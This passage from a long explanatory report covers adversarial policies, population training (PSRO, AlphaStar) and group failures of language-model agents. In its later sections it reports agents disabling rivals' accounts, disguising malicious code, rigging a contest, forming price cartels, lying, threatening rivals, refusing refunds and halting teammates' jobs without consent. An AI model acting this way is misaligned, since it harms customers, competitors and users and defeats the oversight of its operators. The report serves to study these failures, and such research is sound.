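The process also took a lot of training and was not guaranteed to happen. The agents needed 132 million games to reach the ramp defence in the standard set-up, and they never reached it when each learning step used much less data. Fewer strategies appeared when the playground varied less from game to game. Baker and colleagues think the agents would probably not go beyond the six stages in this environment.

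### What self-play leaves out

An agent trained by self-play meets only the situations that its own copies create. If no copy ever lies down in its path, the agent gets no practice against an opponent that does.

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) found weaknesses of this kind in simulated humanoid robots. Other researchers had trained the robots by self-play against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, for at least 680 million steps. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the original training. The new blocker never learned to stand up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The new blocker won 86% of its games, while the original blocker won 47%.

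The new blocker had an adversarial policy, meaning one trained to make a particular opponent fail, whether or not it plays well in general. The challengers in Littman's soccer experiment were an early example. Later attacks on Go programs used the same basic approach.

Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of their games, so only particular kinds of strange behaviour confuse the runner. Gleave and colleagues then blindfolded the runner by fixing its reading of the blocker's position at a typical value. The blindfolded runner beat the adversarial blocker in 99% of games, but it lost to the ordinary blocker in 78%, compared with 47% for the runner that could see. The attack therefore worked through what the runner saw. The result also means that which runner does better depends on the blocker, even in a game where players seem easy to rank by skill.

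The attack did not always work so well. In a sumo game, where a player that falls over loses, the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One of the three opponents fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the attacker did worse than ordinary players against the other two. Attacks were much less successful on four-legged robots, whose bodies gave the attacker fewer joint positions to manipulate.

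Gleave and colleagues also tried retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker. This cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner forgot how to beat the ordinary blocker. Training against both blockers reduced the forgetting. The researchers then trained a new blocker against each retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first one had. The new blockers won by lying where the runner would trip over them, so retraining had apparently removed the weakness to confusing postures but left a different one. Gleave and colleagues suggested training against a growing pool of opponents instead.

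### Building a set of strategies

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, is a systematic way to build such a pool. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, based it on the double oracle algorithm, which H. Brendan McMahan and colleagues had introduced in 2003. Each player starts with a small set of policies, perhaps only one. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

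1. Play every combination of the players' policies many times, and record the average results in a payoff table.
2. Treat the table as a small game in which each player's only move is to choose a policy. Compute an equilibrium of this game, which gives each player $i$ a set of probabilities $\sigma_i$ over its policies.
3. For each player, train a new policy that does as well as possible against opponents drawn from the others' equilibrium probabilities:

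$$\pi_i' \approx \arg\max_{\pi_i}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{-i} \sim \sigma_{-i}} \left[ J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \right].$$

4. Add the new policies to the sets and return to the first step. Stop when no player can find a policy that gains.

The opponents' policies and probabilities stay fixed during the third step, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies. The algorithm runs as follows in rock-paper-scissors when both players start with only rock.

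| Round | Policies in each set | Equilibrium over the set | Exploitability | New best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | always rock | 1 | paper |
| 2 | rock, paper | always paper | 1 | scissors |
| 3 | rock, paper, scissors | one third each | 0 | none that gains |

Plain self-play finds the same three strategies, but each new policy replaces the last. The agent cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and its exploitability is 1 at every stage. PSRO avoids this cycle because it keeps the old policies and computes how often to play each one.

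The choice of probabilities matters too. If the algorithm gave every policy in the set the same weight, it would be a form of fictitious play. The best response to an even mix of rock and paper is paper, with an average gain of 0.5, so the second round would add another copy of paper instead of scissors. Fictitious play still approaches the equilibrium in this game, but more slowly.

In a two-player, zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, PSRO with equilibrium probabilities always reaches an equilibrium if the best responses are exact. But it may have to add every strategy in the game first, as it did here, and the set may not become safer along the way. In the example, exploitability stayed at 1 until the last strategy arrived. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey of the method, that in the worst case exploitability rises until the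 final round. A developer who stops early may therefore have many strategies but little protection. Later versions of PSRO choose the mix within the set that is hardest to exploit in the full game. That mix cannot become more exploitable as the set grows, but it is generally difficult to compute.

### AlphaStar's league

The most ambitious use of a population was in AlphaStar, a program from the AI company DeepMind that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II in 2019. StarCraft players build armies from many kinds of unit, whose strengths and weaknesses form cycles. *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that even training against a mixture of all earlier versions did not produce strong agents. The developers attributed this to every agent trying to beat all the others, whereas a human player improves with the help of friends who practise one awkward strategy until the player has fixed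 the weakness it exposes.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes the resulting "league" of twelve learning agents. Three main agents, one for each playable race, were trained to beat everyone. Three main exploiters were trained chiefly against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses. Six league exploiters looked for strategies that beat the whole league. The exploiters did not need to be hard to beat, and they were periodically reset to their starting parameters, which encouraged them to find different strategies. All twelve agents regularly added frozen copies of themselves to the league, which grew to almost 900 players.

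The main agents spent about a third of their games on self-play and most of the rest on past players, with an emphasis on the ones they found hardest. If the agent beats past player $B$ with probability $w_B$, it meets $B$ with probability

$$P(B) = \frac{(1 - w_B)^p}{\sum_C (1 - w_C)^p},$$

where the sum covers all the candidates and a larger $p$ concentrates training on the hardest. Suppose the agent beats three past players 100%, 90% and 50% of the time. With $p = 1$, it never plays the first, plays the second in 17% of these games and plays the third in 83%. Under a uniform mixture, a rare strategy that beats the agent would make up so little of the training that the agent could ignore it.

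Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the system in smaller experiments. An agent trained by self-play alone had almost the same rating as one that also practised against past players (1,519 and 1,540). But its win rate against the past version it found hardest to beat averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the other agent. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. In the full league, the main exploiters became less successful as training went on, which suggests the main agents were getting harder to exploit.

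After 44 days of training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players. However, it played them anonymously, so they could not study it and prepare a strategy against it. Vinyals and colleagues note that these games do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play. The professional player Grzegorz Komincz said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

The league's agents began by imitating human StarCraft games and were penalized during training for moving too far from human play. DeepMind thought that without this prior knowledge, the agents would have almost no chance of finding successful strategies among so many possible actions. The league was therefore better at finding variations on strategies that people already used than at finding completely unfamiliar ones.

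Smaller leagues have had more trouble. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a five-agent league modelled on AlphaStar's. Its main agent improved steadily, but the league's range of strategies remained very limited.

### Testing populations against new attackers

A more direct test is to train an agent against a population and then attack it with a new adversary. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) reports this test in two simple games. The method alternates between training one agent, the protagonist, against $n$ opponents and training the opponents against the protagonist. The opponents differ only in their random starting parameters. After 25 million steps, Czempin and Gleave froze the protagonist and trained new attackers against it for up to 50 million steps.

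In Laser Tag, two players on a grid score by hitting each other with a beam. Attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to start beating agents trained by self-play, and almost twice as many to start beating protagonists trained with 80 opponents. But each of those opponents trained for as long as the protagonist did, so the defence took 81 times as many training steps as a single agent.

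With enough training, attackers still beat the population-trained agents. Against the self-play agents, the attackers' average results got worse after about 20 million steps, so the self-play agents were more robust by the end of the experiment. Czempin and Gleave suspect this happened because training an attacker against a self-play agent is unstable, not because self-play is the better defence. Results also varied widely between runs, and some of the self-play agents were hard to attack from the start.

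The second game, Simple Push, gave a better result. One player knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the other has to work it out by watching. Training against two opponents made the second player much more robust, and training against 16 did no better. Attackers needed at least as many training steps as their victim to gain an advantage, and even with twice as many the advantage was small. But the original game was too simple for the attack to work at all, so Czempin and Gleave had to add a channel for meaningless messages that attackers could use to confuse the victim. A little variety in training may have been enough to teach the victim to ignore that channel.

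Czempin and Gleave attribute the difference to the number of strategies each game allows: Simple Push has only a handful of broad ones, while Laser Tag has many variations. If they are right, the population size an agent needs depends on how many distinct strategies the game contains, which developers rarely know in advance. Czempin and Gleave think the extra computation is often acceptable, since defenders may have far more computing power than attackers and can limit how many games an outsider plays against the system. Both experiments retrained a policy, and neither agent kept an explicit model of its opponent.

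### Where the method stops

PSRO's guarantee assumes exact best responses, but in a large game the algorithm has to learn them. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) points out that this takes a great deal of data and may not produce a good response. In the second round of the rock-paper-scissors example, the equilibrium over the set is to play paper every time. If the learner failed to discover scissors, it would find no policy that beats paper, and the algorithm would stop with a policy that always loses to scissors. Bighashdel and colleagues mention the term "resource-bounded" equilibrium for such a result, which means only that no policy that beats it was found with the computing power available.

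The set can also grow without covering the strategies in the game. The double oracle algorithm can need exponentially many rounds when players have hidden information. To make each addition more useful, researchers often reward new policies for being different from the old ones. Bighashdel and colleagues cite an analysis by Yao and colleagues, which found that several popular measures of difference have no clear connection to exploitability. A population can therefore become more varied by these measures and still lack a good response to an important attack.

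Training can also miss strategies in games with shared interests. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) notes that the guarantees for standard PSRO do not extend beyond two-player zero-sum games. Suppose two drivers must both keep left or both keep right, and the population starts with drivers who keep right. Keeping right is the best response, so the algorithm stops immediately. It has found an equilibrium, but the agent has never met a driver who keeps left and will crash if it meets one. Lanctot and colleagues reduce this kind of overfitting by giving every policy in the set some minimum probability, but this does not help with policies outside the set.

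The method also requires a lot of computation. With $K$ policies for each of $n$ players, the payoff table has $K^n$ entries. Fifty policies each means 2,500 combinations for two players and 6.25 million for four, and the method must simulate each combination many times. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these simulations as the main computational bottleneck and proposes a version without them.

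### Opponents written by language models

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used language models to invent opponents. In *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025), a language model writes each policy as a computer program. Ordinary reinforcement learning changes a policy in small steps, so it can get stuck when every small change makes the policy worse. A language model can replace the whole approach at once, for example by rewriting a program that moves in circles into one that plans ahead.

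Their most successful method keeps an archive of programs for each side. The language model receives some of these programs and their results, and writes one that is new in an interesting way. If the new program differs enough from those in the archive, the system adds it. Otherwise, the new program competes only with the most similar one, and the better of the two stays. A weak but unusual strategy can therefore survive long enough to lead to something better. In Car Tag, a game of pursuit, the archive came to include simple rules, tree search and programs that learn as they play. The best programs outperformed strong ones designed by people.

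A language model's suggestions draw on what people have written, which helps it find sensible strategies quickly. It is less clear whether it would also find senseless ones that happen to work. The contorted blocker came from trial and error with joint movements, and a model that looks for interesting ideas might never propose it.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to Core War, a game in which short programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. In each round, a language model evolved a new program to beat all the earlier ones. The programs became more robust in general, and separate runs converged on similar behaviour. This may be because Core War has a few broadly good strategies, or because each run explores the same part of the game, in which case extra runs would add little protection.

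*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a staged search in which candidates compete against one fixed opponent until they stop improving, then face a stronger one. The paper presents this as a steady removal of weaknesses. But in a game with cycles, a candidate can beat the latest opponent and lose to one from several stages earlier, so progress at each stage does not show that the weaknesses are disappearing.

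Other recent results confirm that agents learn to beat the opponents they practise against but often do worse against others. *TextCraft* (2026) tested language models that play a strategy game using a written handbook, which a teacher model revises after each set of training games. The handbooks contained counters to whatever the training opponent had used, but only some worked against other players. From the second round of training onward, one student model won every game against a bot that attacks early, so its teacher had no more losses to learn from. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) compared systems that evolve game strategies, using five opponents from training and five new ones. The best combination of system and language model won more than 70% of its games against eight of the ten opponents, while another won less than 30% against many of the new ones. The new opponents were still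 a fairly easy test, because nobody had trained them to beat the finished strategies.

One difficulty is deciding which opponents are different. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) uses tournaments for this, building on the idea that two opponents are different if the agents rank differently against them. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, there could be three agents that each always play a different move. Against an opponent that always plays rock, the paper agent does best, followed by the rock agent and then the scissors agent. An opponent that always plays paper produces another order, so both opponents are worth keeping. If two opponents produce the same order, keeping the second would add little, even if their programs look different. The comparison depends on which agents are in the tournament, since a weakness that all of them share will not affect the ranking.

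### Populations as practice for opponent models

Besides training a policy, a population of opponents can supply examples for an explicit opponent model. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains its opponents one after another and rewards each for acting differently from the average of those before it. The paper cites earlier findings that the diversity of these opponents strongly affects how well opponent modelling works. Cao and colleagues' OEOM system continuously generates new opponents and trains an agent to adapt to them from the record of play.

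*MAGE* (2026) reports some evidence of the trade-off in tic-tac-toe. A language-model agent trained against a single opponent did slightly better against a weak tree-search program than one trained against many. But against a stronger version of that program, the agent with varied training reached a 100% success rate sooner. An agent whose training was split evenly between search programs and simpler, patterned players succeeded 67.2% of the time, compared with 57.8% when the patterned players dominated.

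One system can combine the two approaches. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gives the exploiters in an AlphaStar-style league specific goals, which makes them better at finding weaknesses. It also adds opponent modelling so that agents respond more to what their opponent does during the game. The exploiters widen the range of strategies in training, while the opponent model helps the agent choose among its replies. A strategy that no exploiter finds is still new to both the policy and the opponent model.

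## How can agents that each behave acceptably fail together?

Developers usually test an agent alone or against opponents they have chosen, which measures only that agent's policy. A group's behaviour also depends on which policies meet and whether the agents' choices are correlated, so a group can fail even if every agent in it passes its own test.

Suppose nine agents each have one job to send to one of two servers. The small server can complete two jobs and the large one six, so the group can complete eight at best. If each agent independently picks the small server with probability 0.26, they complete 7.40 jobs on average, the most that independent agents with a common probability can manage. Now suppose all nine base their choice on the same random number. Each still picks the small server 26% of the time, so a test of any single agent would find no difference. But all nine now go to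 the same server, and the average falls to

$$0.26 \times 2 + 0.74 \times 6 = 4.96.$$

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a similar effect in language models. Groups of nine agents chose between services and could complete at most eight requests. In some groups, all nine agents received the same number with their instructions, and in others each received a different number. Both conditions used the same full set of numbers and instructions, grouped differently. In two of the four models, agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions, but the groups with different numbers wasted much less capacity.

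### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. In conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any, as in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as sellers keeping prices high.

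| Failure | Agents' goals | Typical mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Agents predict each other wrongly | Drivers follow different rules of the road |
| Conflict | Different | Many agents make the same choice at once | Agents flood a shared queue |
| Collusion | Different, where competition is wanted | Payoffs reward cooperation that no agent set out to arrange | Sellers stop undercutting each other |

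The match between failures and mechanisms is loose. Wrong predictions can also start a conflict, for example.

Hammond and colleagues demonstrate miscoordination with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older language model. They trained one copy on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Each trained copy followed its own rule correctly, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes. Two copies without this training failed in 2 of 40.

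Equilibrium play would not have solved this, because it guarantees protection only in two-player zero-sum games. Both rules are equilibria here, and a driver who follows one is not protected against a driver who follows the other.

### Wrong models of other agents

Agents can also predict each other's actions fairly well but be wrong about the reasons. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with the company's Claude language models. In one, three copies of the same model worked on one Python program, each with instructions to rewrite it in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed.

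Each agent was only following its own instructions, but nobody had checked them against the other agents' instructions. All the models tested soon treated the other agents as saboteurs. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours. With Mythos 5, one of the most capable models in the test, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. In many successful truces, the agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions, removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide. But the Mythos models often locked out their rivals before reaching a truce, so greater capability did not simply mean better conduct.

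Some Mythos 5 agents ended their fight another way, by agreeing to run a performance contest and keep the winning language. The agent assigned to Rust, a fast programming language, looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for. Modelling the other agents well helped end the fight, but it also helped the Rust agent choose the terms of the contest.

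Anthropic tested opponent modelling more directly with a "listener" agent that had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, without seeing the routes. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, which partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the listener that any scout might be unreliable. A careful listener could identify the liar once its reports contradicted those of two other scouts.

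Newer models performed closer to a listener that knows whom to ignore. As the lying became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy on routes stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' fell to about 62%. The test was easier than many real encounters because the liar followed a script instead of building trust with honest reports and saving its lies for the most important decision.

Agents can also give too little weight to information that only one of them has. In another experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one agent showed that the other was better. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so in about 85% of 400 episodes, and groups of the other models in only 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected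 from random guessing.

To do well, an agent had to realise that the others lacked its information, and the others had to believe what it told them. Making agents more trusting in general would help in this task but make them easier for the lying scout to deceive. Anthropic concludes that trust has to depend on the source and the situation. That requires estimating each agent's reliability separately.

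### Many agents making the same choice

Copies of one language model tend to act alike, especially when they receive similar instructions. When Anthropic asked 30 agents to build a game and started them all at once, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. The duplicate names did little harm, but agents that act alike can also overload a shared resource.

In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. A developer testing one such agent on an idle system might have seen only a persistent agent that got its job done.

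Each agent has an incentive to ask more often than the others. If the others ask once a minute, an agent that asks every second will usually get the next opening. Once the others also ask every second, it has to ask even more often to keep that advantage. No agent benefits from slowing down alone, but all would do better if everyone slowed down.

Similarity can also support cooperation. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument that an agent playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy of itself should cooperate, because the copy will probably make the same choice. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, however, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

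### Problems that no agent treats as its own

A team can fail even when its members share a goal, understand their tasks and complete them. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of agents running the same model. In one task, the agents were told to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

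No program could meet both targets. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. A program that correctly treated 27 of them and nobody else would already cost $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up for lower costs.

Each team had a manager and eight programmers, and each programmer wrote one part. Srinivasan and colleagues ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times. The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team of Mythos Preview agents built the program than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

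The pattern changed in a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. A developer could not have predicted a team's safety from the model's general ability or from its teams' results on the other task.

Srinivasan and colleagues then used a language model to examine the agents' records. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, to notice that it missed patients, and to attempt a repair when they did notice. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. After the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the difference was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. This supports their explanation, diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a shared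 problem to the others. The evidence is weaker for the news task, where the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for safety, with authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole team. Peer review and group chat did not reliably help. In the sepsis task, telling all eight programmers that each was responsible did not help either.

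In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), the agents worked for different users, so their interests partly conflicted. In one setting, the agents of 4 to 16 researchers shared a budget for running jobs. In another, four agents competed for time on the machines that test code before a release. In the third, each patient's agent tried to get an appointment at a fully booked clinic. *Worse Together* compares teams whose agents could exchange messages with a single agent that served everyone. The scores for the first two settings are percentages of the best possible result. For the clinic, they are the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

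| Setting | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the research setting, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved the results at every team size.

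Lack of information explains only part of the clinic's failures. In half of the scenarios, the relevant facts arrived over several calls. For 80% of the patients that Opus 5 teams missed in those scenarios, at least one agent had every urgent fact by the end. Direct messages between agents did not necessarily help. In the runs that Paliskara and colleagues could compare directly, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time without direct messages and 70% with them, although agents without messages could still read shared patient notes.

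Clearer instructions made a much larger difference. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on a same-day appointment for urgent patients, to act on information from relatives, and to finish the booking before ending the call. With these instructions, the Opus 5 teams' success rate rose from 71% to 95%, higher than the single agent's. These agents had mainly needed to know what to do with information they already had.

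### Collusion without an agreement

Competing sellers can earn more by keeping prices high together, but each is tempted to undercut the rest. Repetition changes the calculation. Suppose $n$ sellers with the same cost $c$ all charge $p$ and split the sales equally. A seller that charges slightly less takes almost the whole market for $k$ rounds, until its rivals respond by cutting their prices to cost for good. With discount factor $\gamma$, staying at the high price pays at least as well if

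$$\frac{p-c}{n(1-\gamma)} \geq \frac{(p-c)(1-\gamma^k)}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \gamma^k \geq 1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

With three sellers and $\gamma = 0.9$, the high price lasts if rivals respond to a price cut within three rounds but not if they take four. Updating opponent models faster therefore makes collusion easier to sustain. Each seller only has to expect the others to notice a price cut and respond, so nobody has to propose a cartel.

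Anthropic put three to eight agents with identical costs in a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

Anthropic calls the second result collusion too. But matching prices alone do not prove collusion, since sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price under full competition. The strength of the evidence depends on how far prices stayed above cost, which Anthropic's account does not include for the version without a private channel.

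*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three seller agents would collude on prices. The sellers each had a cost of 10, set prices for ten rounds and could send each other public messages. A run counted as collusive if prices rose over time or sales stayed at 15 or more. With basic instructions, one of five runs was collusive. When the instructions also advised the sellers to value long-term returns, none of the five were, and when a patient personality was added to that advice, three were. Five runs per version are far too few to establish which instructions matter. Because the sellers could exchange messages, the experiment also does not show that they would collude without communicating.

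In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, two agents shut out a third. Agents A, B and C each needed ten hours on a shared processor, but only 20 hours were available at the low price. An agent that finished a stage of work could move one other agent to the front of the queue. In four of six runs, A did this after its first stage, and it never chose B, which was already next in line. When the favour was free, A and C tended to take turns and use up the cheap hours, so B couldn't afford its job. Charging $80 per favour shortened the alliance and made this outcome less common.

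Evidence from a real market is more worrying. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite an analysis by Assad and colleagues, which found that adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in non-monopoly markets overall. These programs were much simpler than current language models, and no experimenter had set up their interaction.

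Unwanted coordination also occurs outside pricing. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes cases disclosed in 2026 in which agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated through channels nobody had intended for that purpose.

### Training an agent to resist adversaries

An agent that deals with strangers needs some protection against fraud and manipulation, but Anthropic's experience suggests that training for this can also make the agent treat others worse. The evidence comes from Vending-Bench, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs in which a language model runs a vending-machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, negotiates with suppliers by email and tries to finish with as much money as possible. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing businesses.

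Anderson reports that Claude models in the Arena lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released with the model, partly explains this behaviour. Anthropic had trained the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. It found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and dropped the training for Opus 4.8.

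Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 but ran its business worse. At the highest effort setting in the single-player simulation, it finished with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. At the next-highest setting, it finished with $5,787, compared with $7,971. Anthropic attributes the decline to Opus 4.8 being easier to scam and worse at negotiating good deals.

Accounts of the improvement differ. Anderson writes that the bad behaviour disappeared once Anthropic removed the training. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still formed price cartels, though less than earlier models. Andon Labs found none of the deception or power-seeking it had seen in those models. Its account is probably more reliable because it ran the tests.

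The comparison does not isolate the effect of preparing for adversaries, because Anthropic removed the business training at the same time and the two models may differ in other ways. It is still unusually direct evidence of a trade-off, because Anthropic itself made the connection and gave up performance to correct the problem. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, an outside commentary, suggests that the change also explains why Opus 4.8 resisted hidden malicious instructions less well than its predecessor. Anthropic reports that decline but does not attribute it to the missing training.

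In terms of the two safety requirements from the start, the training seems to have reduced the agent's losses to hostile opponents but increased the harm it did to others. It changed the model's policy without using an explicit opponent model. An agent with a separate estimate of each partner might suspect a scammer without lying to an honest supplier, but this evidence does not test that.

The problem came back, at least in part, with a later model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as the company's most aligned so far on its automated behavioural audit. In the Arena, however, Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. In one run it reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and carried no clear penalty. OpenAI's competing model, GPT-5.6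 Sol, paid $655 and still won. Opus 5's good audit result did not rule out this conduct in a competitive market, and GPT-5.6 Sol's win suggests that the conduct was not necessary to win.

### From identical models to mixed populations

Most of these experiments put copies of a single model together. Real agents will come from different companies and have different instructions and histories. Anthropic expects their behavior to vary more than that of the agents in its tests, but less than people's would in the same situation.

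Failures caused by identical choices should become less common in groups that mix different models, because different models are less likely to pick the same file name or join the same queue at the same moment. But their choices may still be correlated if they react to the same public information. In the nine-agent study, giving copies of one model different inputs reduced the waste, so developers may be able to get some of the benefit of diversity without using different models.

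Miscoordination could become more common. Copies of one model usually know the same conventions, but models from different developers may not, as in the driving test. Paliskara and colleagues also found large differences in how models treated their teammates. In the research setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back a teammate's job without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. An agent that has only worked with copies of Opus 5 would not have encountered this behaviour.

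Different models can collude with each other. In an Arena match described by the business magazine Inc., Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel among rivals that included models from Google and OpenAI. One model may be enough to start a cartel if the others find it profitable to join.

There is little direct evidence about larger mixed societies. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes an earlier simulation, Emergence World, in which ten agents lived in a virtual town for 15 days. The researchers ran four worlds with a single model each and one with a mixture of models. All ten agents died in the Grok and GPT-5-mini worlds, all ten survived in the Gemini world, and three survived in the mixed world. The researchers ran each world only once. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the simulation, runs with identical rules differed greatly, so the mixed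 result could have been partly chance.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied a more realistic setting for two weeks. Their six agents had email accounts and access to real computers, and twenty researchers tried to make them fail. Unsafe practices sometimes spread from one agent to another. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6, but the two groups had separate chat servers. The study confirms that such failures happen outside simulations, but it can't show how often they happen or whether mixing models makes them more likely.

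### What better opponent models would change

Better opponent models would help most when agents have compatible interests but fail because they misunderstand each other. A driver that recognised the other's convention could pull over to the matching side. The agents rewriting the Python program could have avoided their fight if they had inferred that their instructions conflicted, rather than suspecting sabotage, although a human would still have had to choose the language. Estimating more accurately what others know and how reliable they are would help when facts are hidden or scouts lie.

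Agents can predict each other's behavior correctly and still all make the same bad choice. Suppose all nine agents in the server example correctly predict that the large server will be overcrowded. If they then reason in the same way, all nine will move to the small one and do even worse. With a joint model, they could see that their choices are correlated, but they would still need a way to act differently, such as independent random choices or an agreed order.

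Better models would also do little to help an agent that sees a problem but considers it someone else's job. The clinic teams often had the necessary facts, and the sepsis teams were less likely to try to fix the problem even after noticing missed patients. In both cases, clearer duties helped more than extra communication.

Collusion could get worse, because sellers that detect a price cut sooner can punish it sooner, which makes undercutting less attractive. An agent that predicts how others learn can also shape their learning for its own benefit, as the extortion experiments showed. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems grow more capable, but warn that greater capability could worsen conflict and collusion.

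Designers can also change the rules under which agents interact. The $80 charge in Huang and colleagues' queue reduced the harm without changing the agents, whereas telling agents to behave fairly was often not enough in their experiments. Hammond and colleagues cite a finding that collusion can be harder when the rules allow only larger steps between prices.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues went further in their rebuilt town, where a rule system blocked crimes before they took effect. It refused 341 attempts over 18 runs, and no crimes succeeded. Punishing agents afterwards did not change their behaviour. Two of the three researchers designed the underlying system, and all the agents used the same Grok model. A system like this can block only actions that its designers can define in advance. They can define theft or arson in a virtual town, but tacit collusion is much harder to define because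 every individual price may be legal.

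## What can be guaranteed about an agent that keeps adapting?

A theorem can cover every opponent that meets its assumptions, including ones nobody has built yet, while an experiment covers only the opponents that researchers thought to try. Theorists have tried to guarantee either that an adapting agent's predictions will become accurate or that its losses will stay small whether or not its predictions are accurate. Accurate prediction is hard to guarantee when the other players are reasoning too, but limits on losses are easier to prove, at least in small two-player games.

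### When players can learn to predict each other

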